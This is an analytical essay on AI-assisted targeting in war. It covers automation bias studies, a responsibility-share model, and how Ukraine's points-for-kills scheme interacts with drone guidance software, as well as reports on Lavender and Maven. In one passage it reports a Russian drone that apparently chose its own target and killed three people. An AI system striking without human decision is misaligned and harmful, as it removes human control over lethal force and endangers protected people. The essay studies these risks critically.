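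A more serious problem is that most of these experiments measure how much harm people do, while under the law soldiers may harm some people and must spare others. Every ladybug, for example, was an equally permissible target. A pilot who kills more enemy soldiers because a screen has made him less reluctant may be no worse at recognising a surrender. Only the shooting and bombing games include people whom the player must spare. In one of these games, the overhead view did not measurably increase mistakes, but none of them tested whether points do.

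The laboratory rewards may also be too weak to reveal the danger of rewarding strikes. Most participants kept the few cents or euros they earned, so taking the money could feel selfish. Points earn drones for the pilot's unit, and those drones protect other people. A pilot can accept a doubtful target and feel that he has done right by his comrades, a temptation that participants in these experiments did not face.

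## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Some drone crews now have software that marks vehicles and soldiers on the screen. A person still approves the strike, but may do so mainly because the software has drawn a box around someone. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Complacency is a related lapse in which people supervising a usually reliable machine stop watching it closely.

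An operator makes a commission error by acting on bad advice, for example by striking a farmer whom the software has marked as a soldier. An omission error happens when the operator misses something because the software gave no warning. If software that is supposed to flag civilians misses a child in a doorway, the crew may never look there. Omission errors are harder to guard against because there is no advice to question, but the experiments on the use of force described below test only commission errors.

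People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Air defence crews have erred both ways, trusting automated systems too much and too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which US Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people. An automated aid had made an error, and the crews' established practice was to default to the automatic settings. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

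### From cockpits to missile consoles

The early research came from aviation. In the late 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered, while students with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the advice about two-thirds of the time. In a related simulator study, professional pilots received a false engine-fire warning that no other instrument supported. They all shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there.

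Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. They concluded that complacency arises mostly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also found that automation bias can affect whole teams, so adding a second person at the screen does not necessarily prevent it.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, applied the research to weapons. She studied interfaces for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight and warned that operators short of time would tend to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. She also argued that an interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets operators feel that the computer made the decision.

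A more accurate machine does not necessarily reduce these errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of them with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who have seen a machine succeed hundreds of times have little reason to expect its next mark to be wrong.

### Random advice about whom to kill

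*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how far people would follow a robot's random advice. Participants were first shown pictures of children and of the destruction a drone strike can cause. They then saw eight aerial photographs in quick succession, each for 650 milliseconds and each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then revise the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

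| | 135 students, in person | 423 adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Initial identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants deferred to the robot most of the time, even though it had introduced itself as fallible. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, and a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box was nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid.

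These figures probably overstate the effect on a crew watching live video. The symbol had gone by the time the robot disagreed, so participants had only a fading memory to check, and they never learned whether they had been right. The online group also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring was sensible given that belief, but they were mistaken to hold it without evidence. Participants who felt surer of their first answer were more likely to keep it, which suggests that clear video would protect a crew better than a warning that the software can be wrong.

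The participants were also more easily persuaded to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse. A reward for hits could weaken this caution about striking, but Holbrook and colleagues did not offer one.

### Knowledge of AI and military training

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a suggestion from either an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI.

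The curve shows how often people followed advice, whether it was good or bad, so a drop from 25% to 16% isn't necessarily an improvement. It also explains little of the variation between people, and few participants were near the top of the scale. The human analyst was about as influential as the AI. When both were described as thoroughly tested and trained, people switched their answers slightly more often to follow the human's advice. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a colleague. A pilot can defer to a command post just as easily.

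Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier sample. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for extensively tested advisers (8.5%) as for advisers still in training (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

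This is some of the best evidence that future officers need not be credulous, and it counts against applying Holbrook's figures directly to soldiers. It does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were all American, knew more about AI than the public did, and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the public, which is barely above chance. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI knowledge, but not for nationality or year.

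The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Participants who kept their answer in those rounds did not reject the advice, which makes the 45% figure less useful.

Advice can also change how people weigh some lives against others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant on command exercises. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians. Ten of the 21 cadets with a human assistant changed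 their answer, as did 20 of the 41 with a robot. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

The experiment had no comparison group that answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway or guessed what the researchers wanted. Still, the result suggests that an adviser can influence both whether an operator recognises a wrongful strike and how much the operator cares about it.

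Medical studies suggest that expertise is not enough to protect people from an automated system's errors. In an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The problem persists with current language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using an advanced model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

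### The human share of a decision

A person who approves a strike may have added a great deal to the decision or almost nothing. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure this. They ask how much uncertainty about the person's action remains once we know the machine's output:

human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

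X is the person's choice to strike or hold fire, and Y is the machine's label. H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures how unpredictable the choice is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains once we know the label. The human share is 100% if knowing the label doesn't help us predict the person's choice, and zero if it lets us predict the choice with certainty.

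Suppose software labels 1,000 figures, half of them as targets, and the operator follows 99% of the labels in each half. Before seeing the labels we can only guess what the operator will do, so H(X) is one bit. Once we know a label, we can predict the operator's choice with 99% confidence, and the remaining entropy is:

−(0.99 × log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 × log₂ 0.01) = 0.08 bits

The human share is therefore about 8%. An operator who agrees 90% of the time has a share of 47%, and one who agrees 99.9% of the time has a share of about 1%.

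Douer and Meyer applied the model to an autonomous weapon and assumed that the operator combines the machine's label with independent evidence as well as possible. When the machine's d′ was more than twice the operator's, the human share fell below 20%. Requiring the operator to approve each strike gave the same share as letting the operator veto strikes, because the model ignores time and the effort of acting. They concluded that a simple demand to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

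One objection is that two careful observers ought to agree, so frequent agreement with the software doesn't show that an operator is careless. Suppose the software in the example mislabels ten of the 1,000 figures, five in each direction. A diligent operator checks every figure and corrects all ten mistakes without making any. A careless operator accepts every label except ten changed by accident, five in each direction. Both agree with the software 99% of the time, and both have a human share of 8%. But the diligent operator spares five protected people whom the software had marked as targets, while the careless one probably strikes nearly all of them.

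The measure describes a person's influence over the result, not the quality of their judgment. An operator who ignored the software and decided by coin toss would have a share of 100%. An army could tell diligent operators from careless ones by planting wrong labels in training exercises and counting how many each operator catches.

Douer and Meyer found that the human share of the decision rises when the operator and the machine's designers value outcomes very differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the share was under 10% when their thresholds were similar, but 40–50% when one threshold was more than ten times the other. By this measure, an operator who overrides cautious software to earn points would have a larger share of the decision while exercising worse judgment.

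People do not follow the model closely. For *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) gave 60 students a quality-control task in which they judged the length of rectangles with help from a red or green light. Students with poor evidence and an accurate light should have left most decisions to the light, for a human share of 12%, but their actual share was 46%. They would have done better by copying the light. Unlike Holbrook's participants, they had 30 seconds for each decision and learned immediately whether they were right. Even so, they trusted the machine too little, so people who supervise a machine do not always rely on it too much.

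### How a reward combines with a machine's label

A label that marks someone as a target raises the odds that he is one, so a rational operator needs less evidence from the video. A reward for hits also reduces the evidence needed, and the two effects multiply.

In the earlier example, the operator has a d′ of 2, and lawful targets and protected people are equally common. Suppose the operator also has software that marks 90% of lawful targets and mistakenly marks 10% of protected people, and that its errors are unrelated to the operator's. A marked figure is then nine times as likely to be a lawful target as a protected person, which divides β by nine. Raising the value of a hit from 1 to 4 divides β by a further 2.5.

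| Protected people struck | Hit worth 1 | Hit worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Without software | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| With software, overall | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| With software, among those it marks | 24% | 40% |
| With software, among those it does not mark | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Good software makes protected people safer on average, even after the reward rises. But almost all the risk falls on the people it mislabels, whose last protection is the operator. The benefit also depends on the operator not trusting the label more than its accuracy justifies. An operator who strikes everyone the software marks will strike 10% of protected people, more than without the software.

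A reward might instead make operators check more carefully, because a failed strike earns nothing. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, offer a model of this. A person who wants the best result for the least effort accepts the machine's answer when:

chance the machine is right ≥ chance the person would be right − effort of checking / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

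If the burden of checking counts as 1 and the reward and penalty add up to 5, the person will accept a machine that is up to 20 percentage points less accurate. If the reward and penalty add up to 20, the person will accept a difference of only up to 5 percentage points. Higher stakes should therefore make people less likely to rely on the machine without checking.

Rewards encourage careful checking only when they depend on the right answer. Points for a verified hit give a drone crew a reason to check whether a target is a real soldier and not a decoy. They give the crew no reason to check whether he has surrendered, although conscience and the law still do. Even the reason to avoid decoys is weak, because one kill in 2025 earned enough points to buy nine basic drones, so a crew lost little by wasting one on a decoy.

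In the model, a person gives up more by checking when time is short or when they could earn points elsewhere. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the harder rounds raised the rate of switching by about 3.4 percentage points. Those rounds had both a worse picture and less time, so time pressure alone may have had a smaller effect.

Holstein and colleagues tested their model on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted photographs with the help of AI suggestions. One group earned six pence for each correct answer. Another earned three pence, plus three more for solving the problem without accepting the suggestion. A third could earn a six-pence bonus, but only when the AI had low confidence.

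| | No bonus | Bonus always | Bonus when AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's suggestion | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve the problem but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The bonuses greatly changed behaviour, but many people clicked the button for solving the problem themselves and then entered the AI's answer. Some said they did this for the money. An army that paid crews for independent checks could expect some of them to report checks they hadn't made. Holstein and colleagues report the small differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but gaps of about a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60 would ordinarily be well within chance, so the change in reliance is the more dependable result.

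People paid for accuracy can also remain too ready to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that payment made participants request AI advice less often and answer correctly more often, but did not restore their willingness to admit that they did not know. This matters for drone pilots because admitting that they do not know usually means holding fire.

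None of these experiments rewarded people only for hits, as Ukraine's points system does. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) found that few studies of people working with AI discuss the possible effects of their incentives, and called the field's understanding of incentives fragmented.

### Remedies

Warnings have produced mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified tissue samples with advice from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type, then classified more samples alone. A warning made them less likely to keep making the AI's mistakes. Holbrook's robot also warned participants that it could be wrong, but they followed its random advice anyway. A general warning that software is fallible doesn't help an operator decide which label to doubt. Telling crews which mistakes the software makes, such as confusing spades with rifles, would be more useful.

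Training and experience seem to help, but not enough. The West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, and senior radiologists resisted it better than junior ones, but when the suggestion was wrong, more than half of the senior radiologists' answers were still wrong.

In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer omission and commission errors when they knew they would have to answer for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. It mattered that accuracy was part of what they answered for, so to get the same benefit, Ukraine's reviewers would have to ask how a crew knew that the target was lawful, as well as whether the drone hit it.

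Showing people how uncertain the machine is looks promising if they know how to use that information. All of Holstein's participants saw how confident the AI was. Even without a bonus, they accepted its suggestion 73% of the time on pictures where the AI was stronger and 22% of the time on pictures where people were stronger. Every group saw the confidence display, so other factors may explain part of this result. The display can also mislead, because software trained on soldiers in one season's uniforms might be confident but wrong about soldiers in the next season's, or about civilians in old army jackets.

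Another approach is to make people think before they see an AI's advice, or wait before they act on it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this approach, called cognitive forcing, in an experiment on planning healthy meals. It reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations of the advice did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Holbrook and colleagues suggest the same remedy for decisions about force, but their participants had already chosen an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still changed it when the two differed. By then they could no longer look at the evidence, and thinking first helps little without it.

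A forced delay would therefore have to come while the crew can still gather evidence. In the last two seconds of an FPV flight, a pause could mean losing the target or hitting it without another look. Before launch, an officer at the command post could require the soldier at the screen to describe the person in view before the software shows its label, and then to keep watching that person during the delay. Units competing for points would have the strongest reason to skip this step, so someone outside the unit would need to check that they do it.

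## Reports of AI-assisted targeting under pressure for output

Volunteers in the laboratory often accepted a machine's label without checking it, even though they were under no pressure to produce strikes. Soldiers do face that pressure, and reporters have described how some of them now use AI to find and hit targets.

### What the software does in a Ukrainian drone

Ukrainian drones use AI for two jobs. Recognition software searches the video and marks possible targets. Guidance software follows one target and steers the drone into it.

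Guidance came into wide use first. The pilot flies by hand until the target appears on the screen and then selects it. The software tracks the target and keeps steering towards it even if jamming cuts the radio link, according to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. UNITED24 Media (2026) reports that the software can lock on to personnel as well as vehicles over the last several hundred metres.

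Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. According to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025), Bondar could confirm AI guidance in only 10,000 of the nearly two million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) describes widespread use of AI drones against Russian supply lines by July 2026.

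Recognizing targets is harder. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2026) describes drones whose software finds possible targets, which the operator then confirms. According to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that such software regularly missed targets in battlefield tests that sharp-eyed pilots could see. One developer added that detection quickly becomes unreliable when a target covers only a few pixels.

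Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a human being, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. If that is still true, a box on the screen marks the presence of a person but not whether that person is a lawful target, and a tired pilot could easily read more into it.

The two jobs also overlap. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot called Mex said the guidance system had learned what cars and motorcycles look like. If he places his mark roughly while the drone is still two or three kilometres away, the software adjusts to the vehicle. This helps when one car stands on an empty road, but if two vehicles are close together, the software might lock onto the wrong one.

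Ukraine's stated policy is that a person must make any decision to strike. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI systems there typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. Russia may have gone further. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, August 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had recovered an Nvidia computer module and readable object-recognition code from the drone's wreckage. Developers had earlier told Euromaidan Press that such weapons did not yet exist.

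### The last chance to break off

With guidance software, a pilot can swerve away only until the radio link fails, and can't know in advance when that will be. The pilot can count on having a choice only when locking on.

Bondar puts the autonomous part of the flight at 100 to 1,000 metres. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, one commercial module, the TFL-1, takes over for the final 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 100 metres in under 4 seconds, 500 metres in 18 and 1,000 metres in 36. A soldier can drop his rifle and raise his hands in much less than 18 seconds, but if the link has been lost, the drone will still hit him.

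The legal duty to cancel a doubtful attack requires "diligence", not success, as the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* says of pilots in fast air combat. A drone pilot who checked carefully before locking on may therefore have met this duty, even if the target surrendered afterwards. This means the check before lock-on, when the target is further away and smaller on the screen, matters much more.

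With a good link, guidance could improve the pilot's judgment, because a pilot who no longer has to steer can spend those 18 seconds looking at the target. DroneXL (2026) describes a demonstration in which the pilot of an interceptor drone ordered it to follow a decoy, let go of the sticks, and finally pressed the strike button. Nobody is aboard an enemy drone, so little is lost if the operator stops paying attention at that point. When the target is a person, the value of guidance depends on whether the pilot keeps watching and can still call the drone off.

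Guidance also makes drones more likely to hit people whom crews wrongly chose as targets. By Bondar's figures, if crews wrongly target 100 people, hand-flown drones will hit 10 to 20 of them and guided drones 70 to 80. Without guidance, jamming and pilot error cause most strikes to miss, whether or not the target is lawful.

### The reward for using AI

Mykhailo Fedorov told the Guardian in November 2025 that the military was giving units an incentive to use drones in which AI recommends targets and controls the last moments of flight. He did not say how many extra points they earned, and no published list of point values has an entry for AI. A few months earlier he had told TIME that a kill counted the same whether a person or a program decided when to fire. The government may have added a bonus in between, or he may have meant only that hits with AI-guided drones earn points like any others.

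Later announcements don't settle the question. The innovation multiplier might cover some AI drones, but Censor.NET's *Army of Drones.Bonus programme expanded to snipers and short-range air defence* does not mention AI, and terminal guidance was no longer new by March 2026. hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026) reports a plan to vary points with the strike's range. That could favour AI indirectly, because radio links tend to be weaker far behind the front. A news report held by the AI Incident Database quotes Fedorov on his general aim: "We are trying to stimulate development of every stage of autonomy."

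The scheme would encourage AI guidance even without a bonus, because it awards points for hits. At 2025 values, killing a soldier earns 12 points and a basic drone costs 1.3. If every hit kills, a hand-flown drone that hits 15% of the time earns 1.8 points on average, a profit of 0.5. The Kyiv Independent reports that one AI module costs about $70, or roughly 0.6 points at the National Guard's valuation. On the same assumption, a guided drone with a 75% hit rate earns 9 points on average and costs 1.9, a profit of about 7.

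A crew that barely breaks even on a launch has some reason to save the drone for a clear target. With a net gain of 7 points, that reason mostly disappears. But the calculation probably overstates the guided drone's advantage. A drone that flies on after losing its link may not be able to send the video that a claim requires, so crews may lose points on the strikes for which they most need the software.

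### Strike footage as training data

Some of the strike videos that units upload to DELTA for points also help train AI models. In *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that the verified strikes form a unique dataset, which is already used in training with foreign partners.

Averre reports that the training platform, Avengers Labs, holds about five million annotated images. They come mostly from DELTA and show tanks, artillery, infantry, air defences and Russian drones. Ukraine's own detection system already analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. Companies have been able to train models on government computers but take away only the finished software, in encrypted form. Twelve of the 92 British companies that applied to use Avengers Labs gained access.

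Past scoring priorities could influence what this software learns to find. None of these accounts reports such an effect, but each step of the inference is plausible. Fedorov has told the BBC that motivation changes when the point values change. Crews then attack and film more of whatever has gained value, and those images reach the archive. Software usually recognises best what appears most often in its training data. If crews then strike what the software marks, their videos add more images of the same kinds of target to the archive.

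The cases crews don't submit may matter more. The archive probably contains few cases in which crews recognised civilians and spared them, and a farmer killed by mistake could be recorded in it as "infantry".

Suppose engineers use an archive with 99 soldiers for every protected person to train software to tell the two groups apart. If a person's appearance fits both groups equally well, the software will give a 99% chance that he is a soldier, because that was the proportion in its training data. In a village where half the people are soldiers and half are civilians, the true chance is 50%. A pilot who trusted the 99% estimate would strike someone whose appearance gave no evidence that he was a soldier.

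Engineers know this problem well and can correct for it by adding images of civilians or adjusting the output. DELTA also collects reconnaissance video and satellite images unrelated to points, and only about one in six hits in 2026 was on a soldier. Bondar found that developers often tailor their training data to one sector of the front, which should help where that sector has civilians. To find out how far the points have shaped the software, someone would have to compare the archive's labels before and after a change in point values, then test the resulting models on footage of people crews had spared.

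### Lavender and the demand for more names

The best-known account of AI-assisted targeting under pressure is Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. It draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the Gaza war that began in October 2023.

They described Lavender as a program that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks in, the army allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found roughly 90% correct.

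One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to make sure that it was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in 206 hours. If a tenth were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 people who should not have been on it, and a check of the person's sex would catch only the women. (A separate estimate of civilian casualties came later in the process.)

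The officers also described pressure for output. Superiors shouted at them to "bring us more targets", and on days when too few people had a high enough score, the army attacked people with lower ones. This is the clearest reported case of people accepting weaker evidence because they wanted more strikes. Signal detection theory predicts that a points scheme would have the same effect, though no points were involved here. One officer was also troubled that the data used to train Lavender had counted civil defence workers as Hamas operatives, so careless labelling of training data is a practical concern.

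The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one, and that the program was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law. But in a talk at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of the AI centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had described a machine-learning tool that found new suspected militants from their similarity to known ones. He too said that people made the decisions. His description makes it hard to accept the military's denial that such tools existed. He did not mention the 20 seconds reported by the officers, so that figure still depends on their accounts.

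### American targeting tempo

The US military's main targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources and suggests targets. Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024) quotes Joey Temple, a targeting officer in the 18th Airborne Corps, who could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson also reported that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, so reviewers had many errors to catch.

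Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the same corps, reports that the corps's goal is 1,000 good decisions an hour, where a decision can be either to choose a target or to dismiss it. That goal gives an officer no reason to choose a target over dismissing it, which is an advantage over a scheme that scores only hits, but the officer still has a reason to decide quickly.

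American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that people would always make the final decision on what to strike, and that AI tools did in seconds what had taken hours or days.

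A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people work in parallel and planners may have examined some targets months earlier. Cooper's assurance that a person is in the loop doesn't cover how long that person had to review a target or how often they rejected one.

### Pressure, time and the cost of refusing

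| | Ukraine | Israel, according to Abraham's sources | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of pressure | Points and rankings | Superiors demanding more targets | Speed of operations |
| Time for review | Seconds to hours | About 20 seconds for some names | About 45 seconds for one officer using Maven |
| Cost of refusing | Lost points, often a lost drone | Anger from superiors, no formal penalty described | None reported |
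| Main evidence | Named officials and experts, pilots under call signs | Six anonymous officers | Named officers and press reports |

The review times measure different things. A Ukrainian crew may already have followed a man for an hour before locking on, while the Israeli officer's 20 seconds came after a program had gathered evidence he usually didn't look at. The pressure also comes from different sources. A Ukrainian crew that declines a strike can see what its unit has given up, while an intelligence officer who removes a name from a long list loses nothing measurable but has to answer to someone who wants a longer list.

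Anonymous sourcing is a bigger problem for the Israeli case than for the others. The six sources broadly agree, which makes their accounts better evidence than one person's would be, and they were describing their own conduct, which reflected badly on them. But they may have come forward because they were unusually troubled, and outsiders cannot tell how typical their units were. The named sources had reasons to make the systems look good. Fedorov and Cooper were defending programmes they ran, and companies that sell AI drones have an interest in reporting high success rates.

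All three armies could supply the share of the machine's suggestions that people reject, which would be more useful than any number from these witnesses. If a tenth of the names on a list are wrong and reviewers reject almost none, they are missing most of the errors, however long they spend on each name.

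## Legal and philosophical arguments about scored operators

The best case against scored strikes accepts that a human pilot flew the drone and was free to refuse. It runs as follows:

1. A person has meaningful control over a strike only if the decision depends on the reasons that bear on it, above all whether the crew may lawfully kill this particular person.
2. Points give the crew a reason to strike that has nothing to do with that question.
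3. This reason is sometimes strong enough to change what the crew does.
4. Some scored strikes are therefore not under meaningful human control.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them needs some qualification.

### Control and the reasons for a strike

One could object that a pilot who kills for points is fully in control. Courts hold a contract killer responsible even though he acts for money, because he knew what he was doing and could have stopped. The idea of guidance control, on which the tracking condition draws, seems to support the objection, because a pilot who could have turned away but preferred the points was able to respond to ethical considerations. Nobody coerced him, and the scheme offers its rewards openly.

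The objection is right about the pilot, but the tracking condition applies to the whole system, including the unit and the army. People want human control over weapons so that the facts about the person on the screen determine whether he lives. A pilot who disregards those facts breaks that connection, just as a faulty sensor would. The pilot can therefore be fully to blame for a strike that was not under meaningful human control.

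Points can distort a pilot's decision to strike in two ways. The first is by distorting what he believes. Devitt describes a test of knowledge from the philosopher Robert Nozick, under which a soldier knows that someone is a civilian only if he would not believe it if it were false. By the same test, a pilot who wants a hit so much that he would take any figure for a soldier does not know that the figure he sees is one. The second is by changing what risks he accepts. A pilot may correctly judge that a target is doubtful and strike anyway, because the points make the risk seem worth taking. A second observer with no stake in the score could correct the first pilot's mistaken belief, but would not help much with the second pilot, who already knows that the target is doubtful.

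The relevant reasons also go beyond the law. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, who served in a US sniper team in Afghanistan. A young girl herding goats circled the team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, though the law may have permitted it. A reward for every lawful kill would give soldiers a reason not to show that kind of mercy.

### When points are relevant

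Points are relevant to one military question, what to attack first. If the government raises the points for hitting enemy drone operators because those operators are killing Ukrainian infantry, a crew that targets them is responding to a real need.

Points have no bearing on whether a particular person is an enemy soldier. A crew earns 12 points for an infantryman whether it was almost certain he was one or only thought it likely, provided that the video satisfies the reviewers. The premise that points are irrelevant is only partly true, however, because they are relevant to the choice between lawful targets.

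No published study has established whether points change decisions about status in Ukraine. Ronald Alcala, a US Army colonel who teaches law at West Point, warns in *Gamifying War* (Articles of War, 2026) that rewards could affect how soldiers perceive a situation, especially in cases of doubt. The Colombian murders and the German pilots' rivalry make that plausible. But a crew that attacks a tank in an open field would have done so without points, so the argument applies only where the evidence is unclear.

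A reward could lead a pilot to accept less certainty about a target without making the strike unlawful, because the law sets no exact level of certainty. Someone could then die because the crew wanted to earn a drone, even though the crew broke no rule.

### Medals, orders and survival

Soldiers have always had mixed motives, and armies have long offered medals and promotion. The argument applies to any motive, including revenge or the desire for a medal, but only when it leads a soldier to strike where the evidence would otherwise have stopped him. Points differ mainly in that the government chose them, attached them to individual strikes and can change them at will, whereas it can't remove anger so easily.

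Another reply is that points are a form of command. Commanders have long told soldiers which targets matter most, and a list of point values lets them do this quickly for hundreds of units. This reply is persuasive for choices between lawful targets, where points may even increase the army's control because crews' choices follow its priorities more closely.

As a command, though, a list of point values is incomplete. Devitt's 2023 chapter compares an advance control directive to a contract with explicit terms that investigators can later examine. "Twelve points for an infantryman" includes no terms for one who is wounded, surrendering or of doubtful status. The law of war supplies those limits, so a defender can say that the list need not repeat them. But a commander can also say when not to carry out an order, and a soldier who refuses an unlawful order has to do so openly, whereas a crew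 that forgoes 12 points does so silently and leaves its unit without them.

The most sympathetic reply is that the reward goes to the unit and helps it survive, and a pilot who wants drones to protect his friends isn't greedy. But the prospect of earning more drones is a reason to kill anyone whose death would pass review, whereas the reason to kill a rifleman crawling towards a trench is what he is doing. The law does not let soldiers protect themselves by killing people who may be civilians.

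Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, two US Army lawyers writing for the Lieber Institute, argue that Ukraine's shortage of weapons discourages hasty strikes. Their argument is less convincing because a successful strike earns several more drones.

### Who answers for the point values

If doubling the points for a soldier leads crews to strike people they would otherwise have spared, whoever doubled them shares responsibility for those deaths. But that person does not gain the control the pilot has lost, because a minister who can judge whether the army needs to kill more infantry still cannot see whether the man in the field is raising his hands.

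Devitt says in a 2023 chapter that people are morally responsible only if they act freely, have enough knowledge and ability, and can foresee the consequences. Those who set the point values probably meet these conditions for changes in which targets operators choose, since they adjust the values to cause those changes. It is less clear that they can foresee wrongful strikes, because nobody has published figures on such strikes, though they could collect those figures themselves.

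It is also hard to name the people responsible. The Guardian reported that the Cabinet agrees on the point values, but according to The Lowdown Blog's *Ukraine's 'Army of Drones' Bonus Drives 31% Monthly Increase In Kills* (2026), which carries a Telegraph report, the military leadership decides them. Perhaps officers propose values and ministers approve them. Because the full list is secret, outsiders cannot check who changed a value or why.

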